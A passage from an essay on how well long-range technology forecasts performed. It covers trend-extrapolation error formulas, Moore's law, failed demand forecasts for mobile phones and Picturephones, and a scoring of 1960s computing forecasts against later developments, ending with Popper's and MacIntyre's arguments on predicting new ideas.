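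The two contributions are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At shorter horizons the shocks dominate, and the error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At longer horizons the drift dominates, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A longer record reduces only the drift's contribution, so even with unlimited data, the forecast in the example could still be off by a factor of three in either direction.

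The formula assumes K is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The correction is small with 20 years of changes, widening the factor from 5.6 to about 6.2, but with five years it doubles the squared error.

Dividing the error by the yearly drift converts it into years of progress. Transistor prices fell by about 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or 39 per cent, with a K of 0.24. A thirty-year forecast from the 37 yearly changes on record has a standard error of a factor of about six. Prices are expected to fall more than three millionfold over those thirty years, so a factor of six is only three and a half years of progress. Solar panel costs are less noisy, with a K of 0.15, and the standard error of a thirty-year forecast is a factor of about three. That amounts to eleven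 years of progress because the costs fell by only 0.10 a year.

This may partly explain why computing forecasts score well. The typical transistor error would fall within Mullins's nine-year allowance for a thirty-year forecast, while the typical solar error would exceed it. But this contrast is sharper than usual. Across all the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, K rises nearly in proportion to the rate of improvement, which offsets much of the advantage of a fast trend.

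### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means using only the data up to a past date to forecast years that have since gone by. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. At every possible date they estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

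The errors grew with the horizon very nearly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond suggest that shocks partly recur, so one bad year makes another more likely. This explanation fits the errors well if 63 per cent of each year's shock recurs the next year. With that correction, the factor of 5.6 in the worked example rises to more than ten.

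However, they chose the 63 per cent to match the errors. When they estimated the carry-over from each technology's own record, the average was only about 25 per cent, too little to account for the errors they found. The corrected formula describes well how wrong such forecasts have been, but the reason for the extra error is less certain.

The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved, and so dropped nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. At horizons beyond about 11 years, there are signs that progress tended to be slower than forecast, though the data quickly become sparse.

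Forecasters can also plot cost against the total quantity produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods on past data. In the vast majority of cases, they erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore based his famous forecast of chip complexity on just five data points, from 1959 to 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and extending the trend to 1975 gave 65,000. Moore was confident about the short term but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". He also calculated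 that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers had already achieved by 1965.

Moore looked back on his forecast in his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995) and found that the most complex chips of the decade lay fairly close to the predicted line. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years rather than the ten he forecast, which would make the forecast too high by a factor of two. Even that is less than the standard error of a ten-year forecast from a five-year record, which would be a factor of 3.7 if components per chip were as noisy as transistor prices.

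Moore (1975) lowered his forecast growth rate after separating the growth into its sources, which included finer features, larger chips and cleverer design of devices and circuits. Engineers could keep making features smaller, but he argued that design improvements were approaching a limit because the densest memory chips already wasted hardly any space. He therefore expected growth to slow over the next few years, to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Extending the previous decade's trend would have given a forecast of continued yearly doubling.

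Doubling every year from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 68 billion by 1995. Doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that gives about 380 million. An Intel Pentium of 1995 held nearly 5 million transistors, so the lower figure is about 75 times too high and the higher one more than 13,000 times. This comparison overstates both errors because processors are less dense than memories. Moore avoided the larger error because he knew what the trend consisted of, and Craig and colleagues say trend projection discourages that knowledge.

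The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, differs from both the 1965 and 1975 rates. The law's later success is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it looks. The Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers worked to keep up with it.

### Mobile phones and Picturephones

Moore forecast technical performance, or what engineers could make. The number of people who buy a product also depends on its price, the alternatives and, for a telephone, how many other people have one.

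The standard example of a bad demand forecast concerns mobile phones. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultants McKinsey, who in 1980 projected 900,000 US subscribers by 2000 and concluded that the technology was not worth pursuing. The forecast supposedly kept AT&T out of the business. The figure itself is better sourced than McKinsey's role. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* traces it to a projection that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Craig McCaw, a cable television operator, found the projection there in 1981, and it prompted him to enter the business. McKinsey's role comes from much later retellings, which are careless. For example, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* changes US subscribers to a global market and mobile phones to smartphones.

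The forecast was about 120 times too low, whoever calculated it. RCR Wireless reports that the industry passed a million subscribers less than four years after its commercial launch in October 1983, so the forecast for 2000 had been exceeded by 1987. In 1980, Motorola projected 207,399 phones for 2000 in ten large markets, according to Time's *Shocker in 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would*. Time compares this with the FCC's count of 109 million users, but that count covers the whole country, so the size of Motorola's error is unknown.

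The error formula would not have helped either company. The United States had no commercial cellular service in 1980, so there were no yearly changes to average and no trend to extrapolate. With m at zero, the formula gives an infinite error.

AT&T had erred in the other direction with the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. It launched in Pittsburgh in 1970 with 38 sets at eight companies (BizTech, 2017). The service cost $160 a month, or about $1,005 in 2016 money. Company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Digital Trends puts the forecast for 1975 at 50,000 sets but gives the same million for 1980. The number of sets would have had to nearly triple every year to grow from 38 to a million in ten years.

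Reliable figures for actual use are scarce. Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website, gives a peak of 453 users in early 1973 and five sets still in service at the end of July 1974. If those figures are right, the forecast for 1980 was more than 2,000 times too high.

The Picturephone worked technically, but it needed three pairs of wires instead of one and an amplifier every mile, which made it expensive. AT&T also offered no long-distance service, and the owner of one of the first 38 sets could call at most 37 others.

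A. Michael Noll, who designed the Picturephone booth in the film *2001*, blamed the company's market research. Poly Archives quotes his view that large corporations cannot study a market objectively once top management has committed to a product. The resulting errors would tend to go in one direction, unlike the formula's random shocks. In *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, Wymbs and Schnaars (2004) call the videophone an extreme case but draw the general lesson that not every radically new product finds a large market.

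### Internet traffic and the hundred-day doubling

In the late 1990s many people in telecommunications believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days or every three months. A US Department of Commerce white paper of April 1998 repeated the 100-day figure and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest long-distance carriers of internet traffic. Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, put the real rate at about 100 per cent a year. Business Week and a former chairman of the FCC also repeated the faster rate, Odlyzko notes in *Internet traffic growth*, but nobody produced hard data for it.

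Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year, while annual growth of 100 per cent only doubles it. After three years, the first rate gives about 250 times as much traffic as the second.

The claim had some basis. Estimated traffic on US backbones, the main long-distance links, rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, accepts that traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, but says there have been no real data since 1995.

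A forecaster who extended the growth rate of those two years to December 2000 would have expected about 13 million terabytes a month. Estimates for that month are between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes, so his forecast would have been several hundred times too high after only four years. He could at least have seen from the formula that, with a two-year record and a four-year horizon, error in the estimated drift contributes twice as much to the expected squared error as new shocks do.

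The network's own engineers still disagreed years later about what UUNET had claimed. Odlyzko (2010), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, wrote that between 1997 and 2001 its executives had mostly described growth in UUNET's capacity, not its traffic. Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, recalled a claim about UUNET's own traffic, based on statistics from a limited period, and thought it unfair to accuse anyone of deliberately misleading the public. On either account, the executives were describing one company's network, and the popular version extended the claim to the whole internet. If Odlyzko is right, the popular version also mistook a measure of supply for one of demand, since a company can install capacity long before anyone uses it.

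### A comparison from energy forecasting

Some demand forecasts miss by much less than a factor of a hundred. Craig and colleagues compared long-range forecasts of US energy use with actual use in 2000, which was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The government's last forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules. It was based on assumed growth of 3.6 per cent a year, similar to the previous two decades. Over a little less than thirty years, overestimating annual growth by about two and a half percentage points is enough to double the forecast. In 1975, after the embargo, one of the forecasters revised the figure to 172 exajoules, which was still more than 65 per cent too high.

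| Forecast | Kind of quantity | Length of record | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965 for 1975 | Technical | About five years | 2 times too high |
| US energy use, early 1970s for 2000 | Demand | Decades | 2 times too high |
| US mobile subscribers, about 1980 for 2000 | Demand | None | 120 times too low |
| Internet traffic, 1996 trend extended to 2000 | Demand | Two years | Several hundred times too high |
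| Picturephones, 1970 for 1980 | Demand | None | Over 2,000 times too high |

The table doesn't show how often forecasters make such errors, because people remember several of these cases for how badly the forecasts failed. It does suggest that whether a quantity has a history matters more than whether it measures technical performance or demand. Energy use measures demand, but the country had been using energy for a long time, and its large stock of buildings and machines changed slowly.

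The energy forecasts also show that a small error can be weak evidence of a sound forecast. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980. It had set growth too low for the 1960s and had not foreseen the slowdown after the embargo, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, which was 37 per cent too high. Amory Lovins, who argued in the 1970s for a future of low energy use, was almost exactly right about total energy use in 2000. But his scenario had renewables supplying 26 per cent of the total and nuclear power none, when the actual shares were about 7 and 8 per cent.

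Accurate inputs do not guarantee an accurate forecast. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about six cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both prices were about right, yet they forecast energy use of 168 exajoules, more than 60 per cent too high. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis which found that models of this type give the right consumption only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent how technology would change and save energy, which is a structural error.

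### When a different quantity matters

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they argue that the breaks have not been large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. They measured errors on historical data, so their results already include the breaks that occurred. Craig and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can validate a long-range energy model, because the relationships it describes change over time, and that experts usually cannot estimate the chance that a model omits some crucial factor.

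These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Farmer and Lafond's claim is about the cost of a named technology in fixed units. Even then, it is hard to keep the unit fixed. Their data include television sets, which improved so much that prices from different decades are hardly prices for the same thing.

The formula compares a forecast with the later value of the same quantity, so it does not show when a different quantity becomes more important. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons studied England's energy future through its coal. Geologists had measured the reserves in detail, and he reasoned that the country could either burn them quickly and flourish briefly or burn them slowly and fade. Craig and colleagues say that new technology, including the discovery of oil, proved him wrong. A better estimate of the coal reserves would not have changed his conclusion.

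An excellent forecast of coal's price could still have missed the shift from coal to oil and gas. Farmer and Lafond note that coal, adjusted for inflation, costs about what it did in 1890. Anyone who predicted then that the price would stay the same would have made one of the most accurate long-range forecasts on record. But by 2000 the United States got 22 per cent of its energy from coal and 63 per cent from oil and gas, which the forecaster could not have predicted from the price of coal.

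## How to find what a forecast left out: computing and communications

To measure a forecast's coverage, a scorer first lists the developments that turned out to be decisive, then looks for each one in the forecast. The list is necessary because reading a forecast closely does not show what is missing from it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the text and its end date. A development that became important only after that date doesn't count against the forecast.
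2. Take the decisive developments from a source written for another purpose, such as a standard history of computing or the National Academies' charts of how research became industries. Anyone who makes the list just after reading the forecast will lean towards what it contains or towards its most embarrassing gaps.
3. Write down what sets each development apart from its neighbours. One person controls the whole of a personal computer, for example, while a terminal gives him a share of someone else's machine.
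4. Mark each development as named, described by function only, or absent, and keep the passage that justifies the mark.
5. Count twice, first the developments named and then those named or described by function.
6. Repeat the count with a second list from a different source.

The middle mark is for a forecaster who foresaw what people would be able to do but gave no means of doing it, or gave a means other than the one that mattered. For example, a forecaster who expected automatic libraries to find documents on request had part of the idea of web search. Since such a forecast is only partly right, middle marks are counted once as hits and once as misses, which gives a range.

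### Four documents of the 1960s

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had developed to collect expert opinion without a meeting. The experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, each of which went through four rounds about two months apart. The panel on automation ended with 25 predicted developments and the panel on scientific breakthroughs with 31.

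This section covers only the computing and communications items among Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000. Their article on the next thirty-three years appeared in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of *Daedalus* from a commission that the sociologist Daniel Bell chaired.

The Foreign Policy Association published *Toward the Year 2018* in 1968. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote its chapter on communication, which Siljak revisited fifty years later for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. According to the chapter's subtitle, face-to-face mass communication would become worldwide.

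In the fourth document, the article *The Computer as a Communication Device*, Licklider and Taylor (1968) predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Licklider was a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, according to History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET*. Taylor directed the computing office of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

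These four attempts are not fully independent. Kahn was also one of the fourteen contributors to *Toward the Year 2018*, according to ArtsJournal's *How Futurists In 1968 Envisioned 2018*, and Pierce wrote on communication for Daedalus as well. This overlap may partly explain any gap that appears in several columns of the table below.

### What the four documents contain

Most general histories of computing since 1970 would cover the eight developments in the table, but they were not taken from any single history. They lean towards developments that people often accuse 1960s forecasters of missing, which makes them a hard test. The marks for Gordon and Helmer refer to their final lists. The marks for *Toward the Year 2018* are based on reports by reviewers and readers, so "not reported" is weaker evidence of a gap than "absent", and the book's totals are minimums.

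| Development | Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | *Toward the Year 2018*, 1968 | Licklider and Taylor, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Absent (proposed, then dropped) | Named | Named | Function only |
| Pocket telephone | Absent | Named | Not reported | Absent |
| Network joining independent networks | Absent | Function only | Function only | Named |
| Linked documents open to anyone | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Function only |
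| Web search | Function only | Function only | Function only | Function only |
| Public-key cryptography | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Absent |
| Malicious software | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Absent |
| Social media | Absent | Not due by 2000 | Not reported | Function only |
| **Named** | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | At least 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| **Named or function only** | 1 of 8 | 4 of 7 | At least 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

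Kahn and Wiener named only two of the seven developments due by 2000, despite their hit rate of about 80 per cent in this field.

Web search has the same mark in every column. Gordon and Helmer's panels expected automatic libraries that would look up and reproduce material, and Kahn and Wiener expected computers to search the literature. In *Toward the Year 2018*, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald wrote of a data bank that "could be queried at any time", according to a review on the history site Bunk. Licklider and Taylor described computerised directories for finding programs on distant machines. All of these suggest an orderly collection that somebody maintains. A web search engine has to find pages that nobody has catalogued and rank the matches, of which there may be a million.

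Licklider and Taylor came close to forecasting the web's linked documents. They thought that instead of sending letters, people would specify whose files should be linked to theirs, and which parts. Generally useful data would go into public files. But the links they described deliver messages between colleagues. A stranger cannot follow them from one published document to the next, or add a new document.

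### The personal computer

Some people in the 1960s did foresee the personal computer or the mobile phone. Kahn and Wiener's list includes home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. It also includes time-shared computers, large machines that many people use at once, which homes and businesses would pay for by the meter. Kay leaves out the home computers when he writes that Kahn and Wiener expected people to have a terminal to a central machine and not computers of their own.

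Kay's explanation, that they did not anticipate miniaturisation or how cheap processing would become, is more convincing than his claim. Someone who expected both the home computer and the metered terminal could not tell which would prevail without knowing how fast processing costs would fall.

Kay reports that the list includes personal pagers and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". The phones are an aside to the pagers, and Kay finds it amusing that anyone thought them a way-out invention. An aside counts as much toward coverage as a whole article on the subject, so coverage measures whether forecasters had an idea, not how seriously they took it.

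*Toward the Year 2018* is also marked "named" in this row because NPR's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018) credits it with predicting that everyone would use pocket computers.

At least one expert on Gordon and Helmer's automation panel had the idea earlier still, but Gordon and Helmer lost it in seeking agreement. The second-round questionnaire appears to include a pocket-sized personal computer and a permanent telephone number for each individual, but neither is among the final 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer explain that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and had drawn widely differing answers. They concede that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, and might then have kept items they rejected early. Their study used the Delphi method, and the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting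 of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) reports the criticism that Delphi studies suppress valuable information for the sake of a representative group view.

Licklider and Taylor rejected small computers, writing that the systems they wanted "cannot be developed in small ways on small machines". In their paper, each user has his own console, but the computer belongs to an institution and serves 20 to 30 people at a time.

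Their own figures pointed towards a different arrangement. They estimated the hourly cost of communicating through a computer as follows:

- $5 for one person's share of the processor
- $3 for the telephone line
- $1 for the console
- $1 for software
- 70 cents for storage

The cost of processing had been halving at least every two years, and they expected this to continue, which would bring the $5 share below 65 cents in six years. The cost of the line was hardly falling, and they worried that it would soon dominate the total.

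Suppose someone in 1968 had extended those figures to a person who wanted the whole processor. He would have to pay for all 20 to 30 shares, or $100 to $150 an hour, far more than the $3 for a line to a shared machine. But six more halvings over twelve years would divide the cost by 64. By 1980, a year before IBM's personal computer went on sale, the whole processor would cost between $1.60 and $2.35 an hour, less than the line alone. If he used it only a quarter of the time, each hour of use would cost four times as much, and the processor would take about four more years to become cheaper than the line.

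This rough calculation assumes that a small processor costs proportionately less than a large one and that the price of the line stays fixed. It also ignores what a shared machine offers besides processing, such as access to other people's programs and data, which Licklider and Taylor cared about most. Even so, they were right about the trend in processing and right to worry about transmission. They used the trend to show that a share of a large computer would become affordable, but did not ask when sharing would stop being worthwhile.

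### A network joining independent networks

Licklider and Taylor described their planned network in detail. Each site would keep its large shared computer and add a small one, which they called a message processor. The message processors would pass short messages to one another, storing each one briefly before sending it on, and would correct errors along the way. Someone in Massachusetts could then run a program in California written for a different make of computer. Engineers had already linked two such machines, and ARPA was planning a network of 14.

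Licklider and Taylor expected the result to grow into "a labile network of networks", always changing in content and shape. That phrase is the basis for the only "named" in the row, but a strict scorer might change the mark to "function only", which would leave none of the eight named. The internet joins networks that different organisations designed and still run separately, using agreed rules for passing messages between them. They described the outcome without that arrangement, because their message processors are "all alike" and a single agency was planning the network.

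They also had an advantage over the other forecasters because Taylor's own agency was preparing to pay for the network, so the article was partly a plan. As with Moore's law, people who believed the forecast were in a position to make it come true. Not all of the forecast was long-range, either. Its cost estimates extend only six years ahead, though its picture of life online has no date.

The other forecasters mostly imagined one large system. Gordon and Helmer's science panel predicted a central data storage facility with wide access. Bell, in Daedalus, foresaw a national "computer-utility system" with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, connected to giant central computers. It would provide library services, retail ordering and billing. Bell saw the choice of whether to create such a utility "as a single system" as one of the decisions by which the present was committing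 the future. MacDonald expected global communications to allow the use of "giant computer complexes".

Bell's forecast of tens of thousands of terminals was far too low, but correcting the number would not have been enough to fix it. A national utility with a hundred million terminals would still have one owner, who decides what services to offer. On the internet, nobody had to approve the web or the first search engines before people could use them.

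### Malicious software

Malicious software is software written to harm or take over other people's computers, including viruses that copy themselves from machine to machine. None of the forecasters is known to have named it or described anything like it, although some looked at related subjects.

One of Gordon and Helmer's panels covered future weapons. Its members suggested 58 weapon systems, and the final list of 32 includes trained dolphins, mind reading, opinion manipulation, battlefield computers and the use of computers to correlate intelligence, but nothing that attacks an enemy's computers. The automation panel did consider misuse by whoever controlled a system, since it listed centralised wiretapping.

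Licklider and Taylor discuss security in some detail. A user logs in with a password and controls access to his files by handing out "keys", so that one person can read a file, another can run it without reading it, and a third has no access. They say that security and privacy are beginning to get the attention they deserve. Their concern is people who read or change files without permission. They do not consider a program that a user is allowed to run but that does something he doesn't want.

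Yet one of the main benefits they promised was that people at any site could use the programs at all the others. At the time, about a thousand people at a handful of research centres used the leading shared systems, and many of them were prominent in the field. In such a small group, a hostile program may have seemed too unlikely to mention.

Licklider and Taylor foresaw that software would demand endless work. They end by joking that unemployment will vanish because the whole population will be caught in "an infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". They expected the work to come from adapting old programs to each new generation of computers, and did not foresee the attackers who would add so much to it.

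Public-key cryptography is also missing, perhaps for the same reason. It lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it. Licklider and Taylor's keys are permissions that a user gives to people he has chosen, and their user has no need to send a credit card number to an unfamiliar shop.

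### What the omissions have in common

The documents don't support the explanation that the forecasters were good at devices and bad at uses and institutions. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel predicted legislation by automated referendum, tax collection by computers with access to all business records, and international agreements to guarantee everyone a minimum income. Licklider and Taylor wrote almost entirely about uses, and asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. Bell complained that people who wrote about the future paid too much attention to gadgets, and expected computers to affect intellectual life and organisations more than daily life.

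A better explanation is that the forecasters usually assumed a system would have an operator who decided who could connect, what programs were available and who got the bill. Most of the developments they missed depend on large numbers of people acting without such an operator. For example, anyone can publish a linked document. Malicious software comes from strangers, and public-key cryptography helps protect people from them.

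Licklider and Taylor anticipated much of what social media does, but not all of it. They predicted online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", and thought life would be happier for the members. Each user would also have a program called an OLIVER, which would know who his friends and acquaintances were and whose opinion he valued. But their communities consist of people working in a field, and the OLIVER serves its user. Their article doesn't describe people addressing crowds of strangers, or companies making money by holding people's attention.

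The pocket telephone doesn't fit this explanation at all. A telephone company runs the network, as it did in the 1960s, yet neither Gordon and Helmer's final list nor Licklider and Taylor's article includes the pocket telephone. The explanation also comes from the same eight rows it is supposed to explain. It would be more convincing if it predicted the gaps in forecasts from another field, such as energy or medicine.

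The questions may also have contributed to the omissions. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel for inventions that were "both urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years". They reasoned that need drives invention, so considering the world's needs might help the panel anticipate breakthroughs that nobody could extrapolate. This is a sensible way to find a new source of energy or a cure for a disease, but a poor way to find malicious software, which nobody needed, or a solution to a problem that would arise only once strangers were trading over a network.

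The forecasters acknowledged this difficulty. Gordon and Helmer called it a shortcoming that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs. Time's *The Futurists* reported that forecasters generally conceded the same point. Pierce expected the transmission of pictures and text, and the control of distant computers, to become almost as universal as the telephone, but he added, in a passage quoted in Using Data, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Leonard Duhl's essay in the Daedalus issue is subtitled "What to Do When You Don't Know the Names of the Variables".

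### Repeating the count with a list from 1998

Any list of decisive developments reflects when it was made. A list from the 2020s includes social media because social media matters now. If the choice of list determines the result, coverage measures the scorer's interests as much as the forecaster's foresight.

Kay's 1998 essay allows a rough test. He wrote it thirty years after the forecasts, when web search was still new and social media had not yet spread. He mentions eight developments in electronics that had arrived by then. Six come from Kahn and Wiener's own list, so the second count cannot fairly include their forecast, but it can include Gordon and Helmer's and Licklider and Taylor's.

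| Development in Kay's essay | Gordon and Helmer | Licklider and Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Automation in management and production | Named | Absent |
| High-speed data processing | Named | Named |
| Instant credit and banking systems | Named | Absent |
| Facsimile machines | Named | Absent |
| High-quality copying | Function only | Absent |
| Mobile phones | Absent | Absent |
| Personal computers | Absent | Function only |
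| Internet shopping | Absent | Absent |
| **Named** | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| **Named or function only** | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

On the first list, Gordon and Helmer named none of the developments and described the function of one, while Licklider and Taylor gave the name or function of five. On Kay's list, Gordon and Helmer are well ahead. Their panel predicted a direct link from shops to banks for checking credit and recording sales, and newspapers that would arrive by facsimile and print at home. Both predictions look much better judged from 1998, when offices were full of fax machines, than they do now. Kay called internet shopping "a rather minor novelty".

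Kay's list probably makes Gordon and Helmer's forecast look more complete than it was. Most of its items are things that one group of 1960s forecasters had thought of, and another group from the same period was likely to think of them too, especially since Kahn had once worked at RAND. A standard history written in 1998 would have been a fairer test. But anyone compiling even an independent list would have had to decide whether the fax machine was decisive, and historians writing in 1998 and 2020 might well disagree about that.

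So the objection is right about the totals, but it applies less to the individual marks. Both lists include the personal computer and the mobile phone, and Gordon and Helmer's final forecasts include neither. Kay mentions neither malicious software nor public-key cryptography, though both were widespread by 1998. Scorers can disagree about whether these developments were decisive, but not about whether Licklider and Taylor wrote about them. It is therefore worth publishing the marks along with the totals, and giving the totals as a range across lists. Gordon and Helmer named between none and half of the developments, depending on the list.

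## Whether a missing concept could have been foreseen

It would be unfair to blame Gordon and Helmer for leaving out an idea that nobody had yet had. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that such ideas are unpredictable in principle. Their arguments don't show that long-range forecasting is hopeless, though some readers draw that conclusion. The journalist Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005, in a comment that Routledge reprints, that Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". The arguments also don't apply to ideas that were already in print, and several of the ideas missing from the forecasts of the 1960s were.

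### Popper's argument

Popper wrote the book against *historicism*, his name for the view that laws or patterns in history allow us to predict how societies will develop. One of his main targets was Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism. Popper first published the work as articles in 1944 and 1945, and later admitted that they had shown only that historicism is a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book he claimed to have refuted it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

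1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism collapses.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the resources he knew about. Malthus could not allow for what people would later learn about producing food.

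Popper admitted that this defence was not a logical proof, but said he had one. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary of the proof, which is that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper wrote in the same preface that his argument does not refute every social prediction, because an economist can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional and unconditional predictions. Most predictions in science are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Scientists can make unconditional predictions over long periods only when a system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system is close enough to this for astronomers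 to predict eclipses, but a modern society does not come close to meeting these conditions.

Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can change when the conditions behind it change. Forecasters can accept this and still extend trends. Farmer and Lafond's formula, for example, gives a range of error rather than a guaranteed cost. Popper's argument counts against the historical necessity that Marx claimed, but a forecaster who states probabilities doesn't assume such necessity.

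### MacIntyre's wheel

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre develops an example from Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting the invention requires describing it, which amounts to inventing it.

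This version is sharper because it specifies that the forecaster cannot supply the content of the new concept. MacIntyre restricts it to *radically* new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. MacIntyre also restricts it to predictions backed by reasons. He accepts that Verne foretold aeroplanes, but only in the sense in which people say that Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, did.

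Radically new concepts are hard to identify because most inventions look like combinations once someone has explained them. Linked documents combine the footnote with a machine that fetches whatever the footnote cites. Public-key cryptography seems a better candidate, but even that resembles a padlock, which anyone can snap shut and only the owner can open. MacIntyre gives no test for such cases.

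His second argument comes from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a sufficiently rich system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could predict which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because the program would need to identify only some of these formulas, which it might do without being able to decide every case. A mathematician who gives a conjecture an 80 per cent chance of being proved by 2036 doesn't need a general procedure either.

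MacIntyre lists three other sources of unpredictability: decisions that people have not yet made, contests in which each side tries to outguess the other, and accidents. Any of these can make a forecast wrong even if it contains all the right concepts.

### Replies to the argument

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, says that Popper gets his result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, nobody has it now, but the definition doesn't show that any such knowledge will exist. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. That is true of any such questions, but the exam might not contain any.

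Gordon is right about the proof, though this makes little difference to a forecaster. Gordon himself says he would bet on unknown discoveries shaping the future, and X-rays and nuclear fission are good enough evidence for that without a proof.

His other objection matters more in practice. Even if nobody can know every important future development, somebody may know a few of them. Asimov was right about unmanned landings on Mars, although he could not have known most of what scientists would learn in the next fifty years. Gordon mentions an obvious Popperian reply without stating it, presumably that an unforeseen discovery might upset any particular prediction. Forecasters can allow for that possibility by making predictions with less than full confidence.

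In a 2004 article in the journal *Synthese*, Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics but concluded that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This may be because the argument assumes that knowledge will continue to shape history, as it has so far, which is a general forecast about history.

Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in Partisan Review (1959), called the argument inconclusive for another reason. He wrote that scientific knowledge changes history only when a society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on the society's needs and capabilities, which observers can see and project. Linked documents partly support his view. The idea was in print from 1945 but had little effect until cheap computers and networks arrived decades later, and a forecaster could have projected the fall in computing costs. Malicious software is evidence against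 his view, because it spread without meeting a social need.

MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists cannot reach the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this, arguing that it would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but traced the unpredictability to self-interpretation, because what many events are depends partly on how people understand what they are doing. On that view, someone forecasting social media in 1968 would have needed to foresee both the technology and what people would come to mean by having followers.

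### What a forecaster can still say

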